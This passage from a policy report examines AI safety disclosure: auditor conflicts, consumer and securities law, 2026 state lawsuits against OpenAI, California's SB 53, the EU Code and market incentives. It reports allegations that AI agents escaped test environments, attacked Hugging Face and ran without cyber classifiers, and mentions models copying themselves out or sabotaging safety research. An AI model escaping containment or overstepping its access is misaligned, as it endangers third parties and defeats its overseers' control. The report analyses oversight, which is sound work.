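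The researchers also measured emissions at the plants that stayed under the old system, to see how accurate the ordinary audits were. The auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the researchers found that 59% did. An implausible number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, which suggests that many auditors picked a safe number without measuring anything.

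Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. So dishonest individuals or bad equipment alone can't explain the old results.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system. A standard deviation measures how widely emissions vary from plant to plant, so this is a moderate drop on average, and most of it came from the plants that had polluted the most. The pollution limits had not changed, but the plants had more to fear from the regulator once it received accurate readings.

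### How much of this would work for AI

The most important similarity between the old Gujarat system and the White House accord is that the companies being examined hire the examiners. The experiment gives strong reason to expect trouble from that arrangement. Still, AI auditors may not pass as many bad clients as Gujarat's did, because accounting firms and research non-profits have reputations to protect, and their reports get more attention than a reading from one of several hundred factories. The experiment also tested the new rules as a package, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks or a central fund.

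A central fund looks like the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy to an independent body that hires the auditors, and grant-funded groups such as METR already show that evaluators don't have to be paid by the developers they evaluate. Random assignment is harder because so few organisations are qualified. Even a draw among three would help, because auditors couldn't win repeat work by being agreeable. But the draw would have to exclude any auditor with a conflict of interest, which might leave fewer than three.

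Back-checks would be much less likely to catch a dishonest auditor in a small market. Suppose a second team rechecks one audit in five, chosen at random. If an auditor falsifies ten audits a year, the chance that at least one of them is rechecked is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. An auditor of frontier developers might do only one or two audits a year, and a single false one would have only a 20% chance of being rechecked. With six companies in the accord, it would make more sense to recheck every audit.

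Rechecking also requires a measurement that two people can make and get the same answer. An engineer can put a probe in the same chimney a week later. But if one team rates the risk from a model as low and another rates it as moderate, both may be honest and competent. Auditors offered a bonus for matching the second team would only learn to guess the common opinion. This is Cotra's objection again, and it applies to the broad ratings in risk reports much more than to narrow claims, such as whether outside testers spent 40 hours attacking a model before launch.

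The largest difference is that Gujarat required its plants to be audited. Its regulator could order a plant to close or have its utilities cut off, so accurate readings had consequences. An AI company that doesn't like its randomly assigned auditor can leave a voluntary scheme. The White House could still ask the six signatories to accept a second auditor they haven't chosen, who would have the right to recheck a sample of the first auditor's files and publish the number of errors. That would need no new law, and a refusal would be informative.

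## What legal force does a voluntary disclosure have?

A company breaks no law by ignoring the Hiroshima framework or by filing a thin report. Filing a false report is riskier, because laws against deception cover voluntary statements. Some American states have also passed laws that penalise large developers for departing from their own published safety plans. In the EU, developers can sign a voluntary code to show a regulator that they comply with the AI Act.

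### When a false statement breaks consumer law

Consumer-protection laws differ between American states, but many use a test similar to that of the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator. Under the Commission's test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect what they buy or how they use a product. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

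California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent under the law if it is likely to deceive members of the public. When the state's attorney general sues over a misleading statement, the state doesn't need to find a customer who believed it and lost money.

Courts usually dismiss vague praise as sales talk. A developer that calls its red teaming "rigorous" therefore takes little legal risk, while one that reports more than 100 outside testers could be held liable if there were only 30.

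*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) suggests that a California court could reject the argument that a Hiroshima report can't mislead consumers because they don't read the OECD's website. The case concerned press releases and letters, some of them to university presidents and athletics directors, in which Nike defended working conditions at its suppliers' factories. The state's Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that a consumer could sue over such statements because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales. A Hiroshima report also contains factual claims about a company's operations, and the OECD displays it with the company's logo. The company has also attested that the report is accurate, which makes it harder to argue later that it was only describing its hopes.

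### Statements to investors

Securities law covers statements that matter to investors. A safety claim can matter to them because a serious accident or a lawsuit could cut a company's value. What investors must prove depends on where the company made the statement.

| Claim | Who sues | Must the company have known the statement was false? | Must someone have relied on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer deception in California | Attorney general | No | No |
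| Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Investors who traded the shares | Yes, or have been reckless about it | Yes, though courts often presume it for widely traded shares |
| False registration statement (Section 11) | Buyers of the newly registered shares | No, if they sue the company itself | Usually not |

In a fraud case, investors must also show that the falsehood caused their loss. This is hard to do if the share price didn't move when the truth came out.

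A company files a registration statement before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic is preparing to do this and amended its registration statement on 10 November 2026. A claim about safety testing carries much more legal risk in a registration statement than in a Hiroshima report, because buyers of the shares could sue over a material error even if nobody at the company knew about it.

A company faces less risk under the fraud rule if it says nothing than if it makes a disclosure. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors can sue over a half-truth under the rule's main ban on misleading statements, but not over a pure omission. Suppose a developer reports that outside experts tested its model before launch but leaves out that they found a serious flaw, which the company didn't fix. Investors could call that a half-truth. If the developer had published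 nothing about testing, there would be no half-truth to sue over.

### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

American states sued OpenAI repeatedly in 2026, partly over what it had told the public about safety. Courts have not yet tested their allegations.

Florida was the first state to sue, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with the words "Not so", next to a reference to OpenAI's web page on parental controls. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* identifies two other statements Florida relies on. On its website, OpenAI described safety as core to its mission. In LinkedIn advertisements aimed at parents, it said ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections" and extra parental controls. The advertisements are more useful to Florida, because "always-on" is false if the protections are off for some teenagers, while it is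 hard to think of a fact that would disprove a statement about a company's mission.

Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that the company misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose known risks (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The alleged risks include reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging users to harm themselves. In its petition, Iowa also accuses the company of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions, particularly for children (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026).

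OpenAI replied that it has built protections for younger users that many rivals lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It added that "no system can be perfect" and that it wants state policies to cover the whole industry, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Under deception law, a court has to decide whether OpenAI described the risks accurately. The protections are relevant to whether ChatGPT is safe, but they don't settle that question.

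Texas followed on 23 October, suing OpenAI under the state's deceptive trade practices law. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation and wants a court-appointed expert to approve new models (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). If the court agreed, a suit over marketing would lead to compulsory review by an expert OpenAI had not chosen.

All these suits concern a consumer product. California's, filed on 16 November, is more relevant to voluntary safety reporting because it concerns how OpenAI tests models before they go on sale. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in research environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out. Hiroshima reports contain many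 similar statements.

California calls the assurances misleading because of the July attack on Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping, broke its own internal policies, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. To win on deception, the state will have to connect those events to particular statements and show that the statements were likely to deceive. OpenAI could argue that "robust" is too vague to be false, or that people choosing a chatbot don't care how the company tests unreleased models. The state also makes a public nuisance claim, which concerns interference with rights that the public shares and could succeed even if everything OpenAI published was true.

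The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to investigators losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Disclosing only some of the incidents isn't deceptive in itself, but it could be if the company led readers to think the list was complete.

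OpenAI has said it has improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026). In August, the company announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring. These changes are relevant to what a court should order now, but much less to whether the earlier assurances were accurate.

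The size of any penalty depends on what the court counts as one violation. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, a small amount for a large developer. If it instead counted one violation for each of one million Californians who had received a misleading statement, the total would be $5 billion. Consumer cases can be very expensive. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the October suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

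### SB 53 makes a company's own plan binding

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to make some disclosures. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most organizations that file Hiroshima reports are far too small for these duties to apply to them.

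A company covered by the law must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, including those from models the company uses only internally. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of the role outside evaluators played. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it can no longer weaken a promise without telling anyone.

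Other information goes only to the state. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), developers have to report on the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but only 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

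SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue, and a company that loses can owe up to $1 million per violation. Claims about teenagers' safety generally fall outside the rule because they don't concern catastrophes, so states still need ordinary consumer law for those.

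The law's main weakness is that it sets no minimum standard for the safety plan, so a company could comply fully with a plan that demands very little. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI company monitoring group the Midas Project, summed up the requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation of a breach in February 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in its own framework. The group said the framework required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that tests and expert judgement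 had shown this one couldn't. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure such independence.

Before SB 53, a dispute over whether a company had followed its framework would have been an argument about blog posts. Now a court could have to interpret the framework, and an unclear sentence could decide whether the company violated the law. The good-faith exemption covers false statements, but it doesn't clearly protect a company that fails to follow its framework. A careful lawyer would therefore want the company to promise less or to use looser wording. For SB 53 to work, the attorney general has to challenge frameworks that are so vague that a company couldn't violate them.

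The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the Codex release. When California sued OpenAI in November, it listed the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute on the front of its complaint, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law is older and broader than SB 53 and doesn't require a catastrophe. It also lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice, so the state could still bring SB 53 into the case.

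Public enforcement is only part of SB 53's first-year record. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that the law is also supposed to generate evidence for later policy. It says California still has to settle how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though it also calls for more state checking, which developers might not welcome. New York has passed a law with nearly the same text as SB 53, and Illinois has gone further.

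### State laws on audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year, so a developer it covers can't cancel an audit to avoid a bad result. The law also sets rules on what auditors can see, how long companies must keep the results and what companies must publish, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The signatories of the White House accord have also promised to hire auditors, but they haven't promised to publish the findings by a particular date.

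California has focused on auditors. Under SB 813, a state agency will bring together working groups to write standards for auditors. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone who isn't on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. The requirement could keep out firms that sell easy approvals. It could also affect research groups such as METR if the state classes their reviews as audits. Virginia's HB 797 only directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license auditors and to recommend a law.

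The Transparency Coalition campaigns for these laws and advised on some of the bills, so its optimism about them is unsurprising. Illinois has made an annual audit compulsory, but the developer writes much of what the auditor will test. The audit will show whether the developer followed its framework only if the framework contains criteria that an auditor can apply.

Congress could override these state rules, but it apparently had not by 10 November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* described the federal government as still grappling with the same questions. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. Even if Congress did override AI-specific laws, it might leave general consumer law alone, and suits like those against OpenAI could continue.

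### What signing the EU Code changes

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models whether or not they sign the Code of Practice. Signatories can use the Code to show that they meet those duties. Developers that don't sign, such as Meta, which announced its refusal in July 2025, have to find another way to show the European Commission that they comply. They may face more questions and be less certain that their answers will satisfy the Commission.

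The Commission can't fine a signatory merely for departing from the Code. But a signatory that departs from it loses its easiest way of proving compliance and gives the Commission a reason to investigate. Breaching the Act's rules on general-purpose models can cost a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act as passed allowed the Commission to impose these fines from August 2026, and the Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when setting them. By contrast, a company gets no legal protection from filing a Hiroshima report.

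In August 2025, the month before SB 53 became law, OpenAI (2025) encouraged California to treat developers as compliant "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework" such as the Code, or make a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have reduced duplicate paperwork, but a company could have signed the Code, failed to follow it, and still been treated as compliant. SB 53 didn't make signing the Code count as compliance.

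### One security record for two reports

The paperwork does overlap a good deal. In June 2026 CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire with the AI Act and the Code. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80% of the questions refer to matters the EU rules cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the rules.

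The 58% applies only to the 80% of questions that touch on EU requirements, so a little under half of the whole questionnaire (0.80 × 0.58 ≈ 0.46) aligns with those requirements at least partly. If CeSIA counted the 31 numbered questions, about 25 touch on EU requirements, and about 14 of those align at least partly. For the other 11 or so, a company that has prepared for the AI Act will have something relevant in its files but may have to write a new answer.

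Companies could reuse their answers to the Hiroshima cybersecurity question when reporting under the Code. Hiroshima filers tick the controls they use on four lists and then describe them in writing. Under Measure 7.3 of the Code, signatories send the EU's AI Office "a description of all security mitigations implemented". The Code also requires them to protect against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves out of the company.

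Suppose a developer requires two employees to approve every copy of its model weights. Its security team records when the rule began, which systems it covers and every approval since. The developer describes the rule in detail to the AI Office and names the systems. In its submission to the OECD, it ticks the boxes that fit and writes that every copy has needed two approvals since March, but leaves out the systems' names because they would help a thief. An auditor can check both statements against the same approvals.

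Reusing a Hiroshima answer for the Code is harder than the reverse, because the Code requires all the security measures, while a Hiroshima filer can leave some out. The report to the AI Office is also confidential, and Ségerie and Salter present the Hiroshima report as a way to make the same practices visible to the public and to companies' peers. The AI Office can also compare the two reports, and it has good reason to ask about any control that a company claims publicly but leaves out of its confidential report.

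### Does liability make companies say less?

Companies' lawyers have long worried that anything a company publishes could later be quoted against it. In August 2026, attorneys general from several states wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), quotes the company's own disclosure that its agent ran "without production classifiers used to prevent models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity".

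Four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Much of the introduction to their complaint, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on the companies' own warnings. The non-profits cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes very badly, a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms, and Anthropic's statement to investors about how large a catastrophe could be. They write that "Defendants have been frank" and use that frankness to argue that the companies know their systems are dangerous and should have to stop. A lawyer who reads this complaint could reasonably advise a client to publish fewer warnings.

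Nike responded to the ruling in *Kasky* by deciding not to release its corporate responsibility report for 2002 outside the company. The case was settled in 2003. Nike resumed public reporting in 2005 and published a list of the factories that made its products, which was more specific than anything it had disclosed before.

OpenAI's conduct in the autumn of 2026 is some evidence against the objection. Its public page listed 19 incidents on 16 October, two days after the eight states sued. When California sued a month later, it counted 27 public disclosures. If the two counts cover the same kind of case, OpenAI kept publishing after the eight states sued. It may have done so under pressure, since California had served a subpoena on 30 September and would probably have learned of the cases anyway. But the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators detailed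 information about all the incidents it knew of, and sent mostly public material and redacted messages.

The effect of liability probably depends on the kind of statement. Liability should discourage false assurances, as intended, and readers can then trust the remaining assurances more. It is more harmful when it discourages companies from admitting failures, because outsiders have few other ways to learn about them. It also favours vague statements over precise ones, because a single gap can disprove a promise of "always-on" protection.

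Lawmakers can reduce these side effects without letting companies lie. They can protect honest mistakes, as SB 53 does for reasonable statements made in good faith. They can let companies send the most sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, which Delaney and colleagues recommend for defences against insider threats. They can also require every large developer to publish specific information. When disclosure is voluntary, a company can avoid the legal risk by staying silent, while its more open competitors bear it. A duty to publish removes most of the advantage of silence, although a company can still publish only what the law requires.

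### What happened when emissions reporting became compulsory

Companies' reports on their greenhouse gas emissions also began as voluntary, with inconsistent formats and vocabulary. According to Saeri and colleagues, researchers then collected and compared the reports, an international task force recommended a common format in 2017, and standard-setters and governments later built on it to make reporting mandatory. They place AI risk reporting at the start of this path, with the Hiroshima framework as an initial attempt at a standard.

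Their evidence that compulsion changes behaviour comes from a 2021 study by Benedikt Downar and four co-authors. The study compared British listed companies with similar European ones before and after Britain made the British companies include emissions in their annual reports. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to those of the European companies. The comparison helps account for other causes of changing emissions across Europe, such as energy prices. The British companies' profit margins did not fall significantly.

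Two details limit what the study shows about AI. Britain introduced its requirement in 2013, four years before the task force published its recommendations, so the mandate came before the common framework had matured. Britain could act that early because companies already knew how to measure the quantity they had to report.

The study also relied on emissions data from the EU's carbon market, where factories and power stations already had to report verified figures. The British rule added little new information about those sites, but it put each company's total in a document that directors and shareholders read. That seems to have been enough to change behaviour, though only because the underlying figures were reliable. A company free to define its own emissions could have reported a reduction by changing the definition.

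No equivalent figure exists for the safety of an AI company, and making Hiroshima reports compulsory in their present form would mainly produce more text. A government that wanted to copy the British approach could start with a narrower measure, such as the number of times a developer's agents accessed a system without permission. To make the counts comparable, it would have to define such an incident and require every developer to search its logs in the same way.

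## Do customers, insurers and investors act on disclosures?

No law rewards a company for filing a Hiroshima report, so any reward has to come from customers, insurers or investors. At a University of Tokyo event in November 2025, an official from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications said the reports give users and markets access to safety information (Tokyo College, 2026). A company benefits only if someone reads its report and then chooses it as a supplier, charges it a lower premium or pays more for its shares. Filers often mention such benefits, but there is very little evidence that they receive them.

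### What filers hope to gain

In April and May 2025, the Japanese researchers Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to file (*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, 2025). The online interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes per company and were mostly with the people who had written the reports. Interviewees spoke anonymously and for themselves rather than their companies, which probably made them franker. Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the other four were Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google. The eight filers not interviewed include Anthropic and nearly all the smallest firms, so the findings mainly describe large companies.

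The interviewees had five audiences in mind, and companies differed in which they put first:

- **International bodies**, such as the OECD. Companies wanted to be visible in AI governance and to show that they follow emerging global norms.
- **Governments and regulators.** Companies hoped to gain their trust and influence future rules.
- **Business customers and technical partners.** Companies wanted to clarify contracts and who is accountable for which risks.
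- **The general public**, including shareholders and students looking for jobs. Here the aims were trust and a better brand.
- **Their own staff**, who might come to share an understanding of how the company governs AI.

Only some of these readers could bring the company money. Filers that sell to other businesses thought a report could help customers assess suppliers and decide what to buy. The researchers interviewed no customers, so this is only the sellers' view. Several interviewees said outsiders did not yet understand why the framework mattered. One thought it would become "a strong driving force" if shareholders and institutional investors came to value it, which implies they did not yet.

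The same researchers' *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2025), which is meant to help companies file, more confidently describes transparency as "a key factor directly influencing investment decisions" but gives no figures. The companies' own accounts in the handbook are more modest. Muneki Nemoto of NTT reports media coverage that presented the company as a leader in managing AI risk, and closer cooperation within the group. Koichi Takagi of KDDI, a Japanese telecoms operator, mentions stronger trust and a useful internal review, but neither he nor Nemoto mentions a contract.

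KDDI also had a generative AI model draft its answers from public information in seconds, and staff then checked them. This was a sensible way to save time and protect confidential information. But a customer could give a model the same questions and sources, so a report written this way adds little except the company's confirmation that the answers are accurate.

A flyer from Tokyo College (2025) promises companies more credibility in procurement and investment decisions. It also advertises that no audit is required, which makes filing easier for small firms. The second selling point weakens the first, because a cautious buyer has less reason to believe a report that nobody has checked.

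The number of filers doesn't show that customers reward filing, since a company could reasonably file just in the hope that a customer will someday ask for the report. Suppose a report costs $2,000 in staff time and one extra contract would earn the supplier $50,000. Filing is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of winning that contract by at least four percentage points.

### Salesforce's case for a competitive advantage

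Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, has made the most explicit commercial argument for filing. Paula Goldman, who leads its Office of Ethical and Humane Use, made it in July 2026 in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. This is the view of a participant that also contributed to both versions of the questionnaire.

Goldman argues that public reports on a single platform start a "race to the top" by letting companies demonstrate responsible practice instead of asking for trust. She also expects a common format to save money. A multinational customer now must prepare separate compliance documents for each jurisdiction, even if it uses the same AI agent and safeguards everywhere. If regulators in Tokyo and Brussels both accepted one set of answers, a supplier that had filed them would be cheaper to deal with. Small firms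 would gain the most, because they can't afford a compliance team for every market.

The saving is plausible, and the Hiroshima questionnaire overlaps a fair amount with the EU rules. But the saving depends on regulators accepting the answers, and the OECD states that filing does not count as compliance with any other framework. Goldman doesn't cite a contract that Salesforce won because of its report, or a customer that rejected a rival for not having one.

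She compares the framework to the security standard for card payments, which let small shops accept cards worldwide. Shops followed that standard because card networks made it a condition of accepting their cards, and refusing would have lost them sales. The largest merchants also have to undergo an outside assessment. But no comparable group of buyers has made a Hiroshima report a condition of doing business.

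Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) is more cautious. The organisation, which represents business in OECD discussions, called the framework a "promising potential tool". It named mostly regulatory benefits, such as more consistent rules for companies that operate in several countries.

The filers' objections to scoring are also hard to reconcile with the idea that reporting gives them a competitive advantage, because a supplier can't win business with a report that customers can't compare with its rivals' reports. Ema and colleagues showed a sample ranking to interviewees, officials and academics at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, and some of them strongly objected. The researchers came to agree, rightly, that crude scores could do harm. They cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people start aiming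 for it, and they want audit firms, rating agencies and journalists to avoid simple rankings.

### What government buyers require

Although Japan launched the Hiroshima process, its government's purchasing rules don't explicitly reward companies that file Hiroshima reports. Ministries have to follow the Digital Agency's guideline on buying and using generative AI, *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), which took effect on 1 September 2026. It mentions the Hiroshima Code as background, but none of the 33 requirements in its checklist for choosing suppliers names a Hiroshima report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report.

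Hamamoto (2026), in *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI*, counts 20 basic requirements, seven that apply only in certain situations, and six that can earn a bidder extra points. A bidder can earn these points for a system that suits Japanese language and culture or uses less energy, but not for publishing a safety report.

A Hiroshima report could still help a bidder meet two of the basic requirements. Bidders must be able to declare that they follow the common principles in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, and they must have AI governance in place. As evidence of governance, the Digital Agency suggests material showing the organisation's approach to it. A Hiroshima report would fit that description, but so would an internal policy. Officials decide case by case whether to request supporting material, so a bidder's declaration may sometimes be enough.

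The technical requirements call for evidence about the specific system, so a company-wide report isn't enough. To show that the system limits harmful output, a supplier might provide a measured score and explain how it was calculated. To show that the system limits false information, the supplier might ask a different model the same factual questions and compare the answers.

The rules for cloud services are an example of a buyer relying heavily on evidence. If a service will handle confidential information, ministries must in principle choose it from the list kept under ISMAP, the government's security assessment scheme. A supplier that isn't on the list will normally lose the business, however good its published reports are. A listed supplier must still meet the AI requirements.

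Ministries can also negotiate for information that the public never sees. The guideline advises them to consider contract terms that let them obtain data from the supplier and carry out an audit after a serious incident. They are less able to demand a guarantee of quality. Hamamoto quotes a note on contracts that says suppliers may find it hard to promise a given level of accuracy and recommends technical help with improvements instead. Grossman's idea that a seller can prove quality by offering a warranty may therefore not work for many of these systems.

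The Digital Agency has not set specific purchasing requirements for AI agents, although its wider governance arrangements cover them. The Hiroshima framework could help fill this gap. Version 2.0 of its questionnaire lists controls for agents, which a ministry could use to decide what to ask a bidder.

Other governments also treat the framework as reference material. A Canadian toolkit for small firms that deploy AI lists it as a useful resource, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026). The listing may make small buyers aware of the framework, but it doesn't give a filer an advantage in a tender. Some public buyers are still working out which products contain AI. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a template for public agencies, has a checklist that helps procurement officers do this.

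System cards have attracted more interest from customers than Hiroshima reports have. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, under which federal agencies buying large language models should obtain from the supplier, among other documents, an acceptable use policy and a model, system or data card. A developer that wants federal customers therefore has a commercial reason to write a card. However, the memorandum carries out an order against ideological bias in government AI and sets no limit on the risks a card may reveal, so a supplier can satisfy the request with a card that describes a risky model.

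### What corporate buyers can get privately

Large companies can demand evidence from their suppliers, and some ask for certificates. Microsoft's programme for checking its suppliers, for instance, accepts ISO/IEC 42001 certification as evidence from firms that provide AI systems. Certification might therefore help a supplier win Microsoft's business, even though it doesn't measure how well a model performs.

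Developers that sell mainly to businesses scored higher on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which suggests that corporate customers care about documentation. But these developers disclose much of it through contracts. A bank that negotiates access to test results under a confidentiality agreement has little need for a less detailed public report. The customers best able to demand better public reports may therefore have the least reason to, while a small business that can't negotiate has to rely on whatever is public.

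The handbook by Ema and colleagues describes a limited role for the reports that seems realistic. Client companies could use them as "initial materials" when they check a supplier, and request more detail before committing to a larger deal. A report might then help a supplier get onto a shortlist. This is still only a possible use, because the handbook describes how readers may approach the reports, not how customers have behaved.

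Amazon and SoftBank had not renewed their 2025 reports by the end of November 2026. This is some indirect evidence that important customers were not checking for a current report, because if they had been, both companies would have had a strong reason to file one. To measure properly how filing affects customers' choices, a researcher could track how often suppliers win tenders before and after they file, and compare the change with that of similar suppliers that never filed.

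### Insurers

Insurers have a direct interest in whether safety claims are true, because they may have to pay when something goes wrong. So far, one of their most visible responses to AI has been to exclude it from cover. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury and property damage arising from generative AI.

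W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, including those that protect company directors. It applies to claims about a company's statements on AI, so directors whose policy had this exclusion might not be covered if investors sued over a misleading transparency report.

Exclusions like these apply to careful and careless companies alike, so an audit doesn't improve a policyholder's coverage unless the insurer agrees to remove the exclusion in return. Insurers have reason to hesitate, because thousands of businesses may rely on the same model, and one flaw could cause all of them to claim at once. An audit of how one of those businesses uses the model does little to reduce that risk.

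Some specialist firms do use evidence to decide whom to cover. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI product performs worse than expected. It assesses the product first to establish a baseline for measuring any decline. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched the same year with a plan to combine a standard for AI agents, audits against that standard, and insurance. Both firms examine particular products, so they need evidence that a company-wide Hiroshima report rarely contains.

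Insurers seldom publish how they price individual policies, so it is harder to establish whether such evidence makes insurance cheaper. No insurer is publicly known to have given a discount for a Hiroshima report. For a full audit, suppose an insurer covers a loss of $10 million and thinks there is a 2% chance of it each year, so it expects to pay $200,000 a year on average. If the audit convinces the insurer that the chance is only 1%, the expected payment falls by $100,000. That is well below the $300,000 or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate even their most basic audit would cost. With $50 million of cover, the expected saving would be $500,000 and the audit could pay for itself. Insurance is therefore more likely to encourage audits at companies that buy a lot of cover than at small ones.

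### Investors

Investors increasingly see trustworthy AI as relevant to a company's business, but they struggle to tell which companies manage AI's risks well and which only make promises. Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes and colleagues (2026) report this in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, an article on the OECD's website that draws on a meeting of investment experts. They write that trustworthiness is "rarely assessed in practice", even though 61% of all venture capital went to AI in 2025.

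They also find that investors have no common disclosure framework or comparable indicators for evaluating it consistently. When the article appeared in October 2026, the OECD had been running the Hiroshima framework for 20 months and had just published 31 new reports. The article's main complaint therefore implies that investors could not use those reports to compare companies.

Caira and colleagues expect demand to grow because people use AI more when they trust it, which creates larger markets and attracts investment. They may be right in the long run. But the 61% figure shows that a lack of comparable disclosures has not stopped AI companies from raising money, so an individual company is under little financial pressure to provide them.

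Some investors are at least discussing the subject. Project Liberty Institute (2026) reports that it and its partners have engaged more than 200 venture capital firms and their backers, who together represent over $6 trillion in capital. That figure does not measure how much money investors have moved because of AI disclosures.

Stock prices could provide better evidence. Researchers often compare the change in a company's share price just after an announcement with the change at similar companies. If a developer's shares fell by 3% on the day it disclosed a serious incident, while its peers' shares fell by 1%, the difference of two percentage points would be a rough estimate of the effect. This method is difficult to apply to the most important AI developers. Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026, so it had no public share price. Google and Microsoft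 have one, but news about their other businesses can easily hide the effect of a safety document.

Anthropic's share offering may also show that investors have little need for a voluntary report. Investors who want to know about a developer's risks will reasonably start with the registration statement, where errors carry legal liability. A Hiroshima report will matter to them only if it adds information that isn't in the statement.

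Supporters of the Hiroshima framework often point to the growth of investing based on environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. Good evidence shows that investors can respond to such information when it is simple. In 2016 the research firm Morningstar began rating mutual funds on sustainability, from one globe to five. *Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2019) found that the top rating brought funds more than $24 billion in net inflows, while the bottom rating led to net outflows of more than $12 billion. Morningstar had compared the funds for investors, but readers of Hiroshima reports have to make their own comparisons.

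### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

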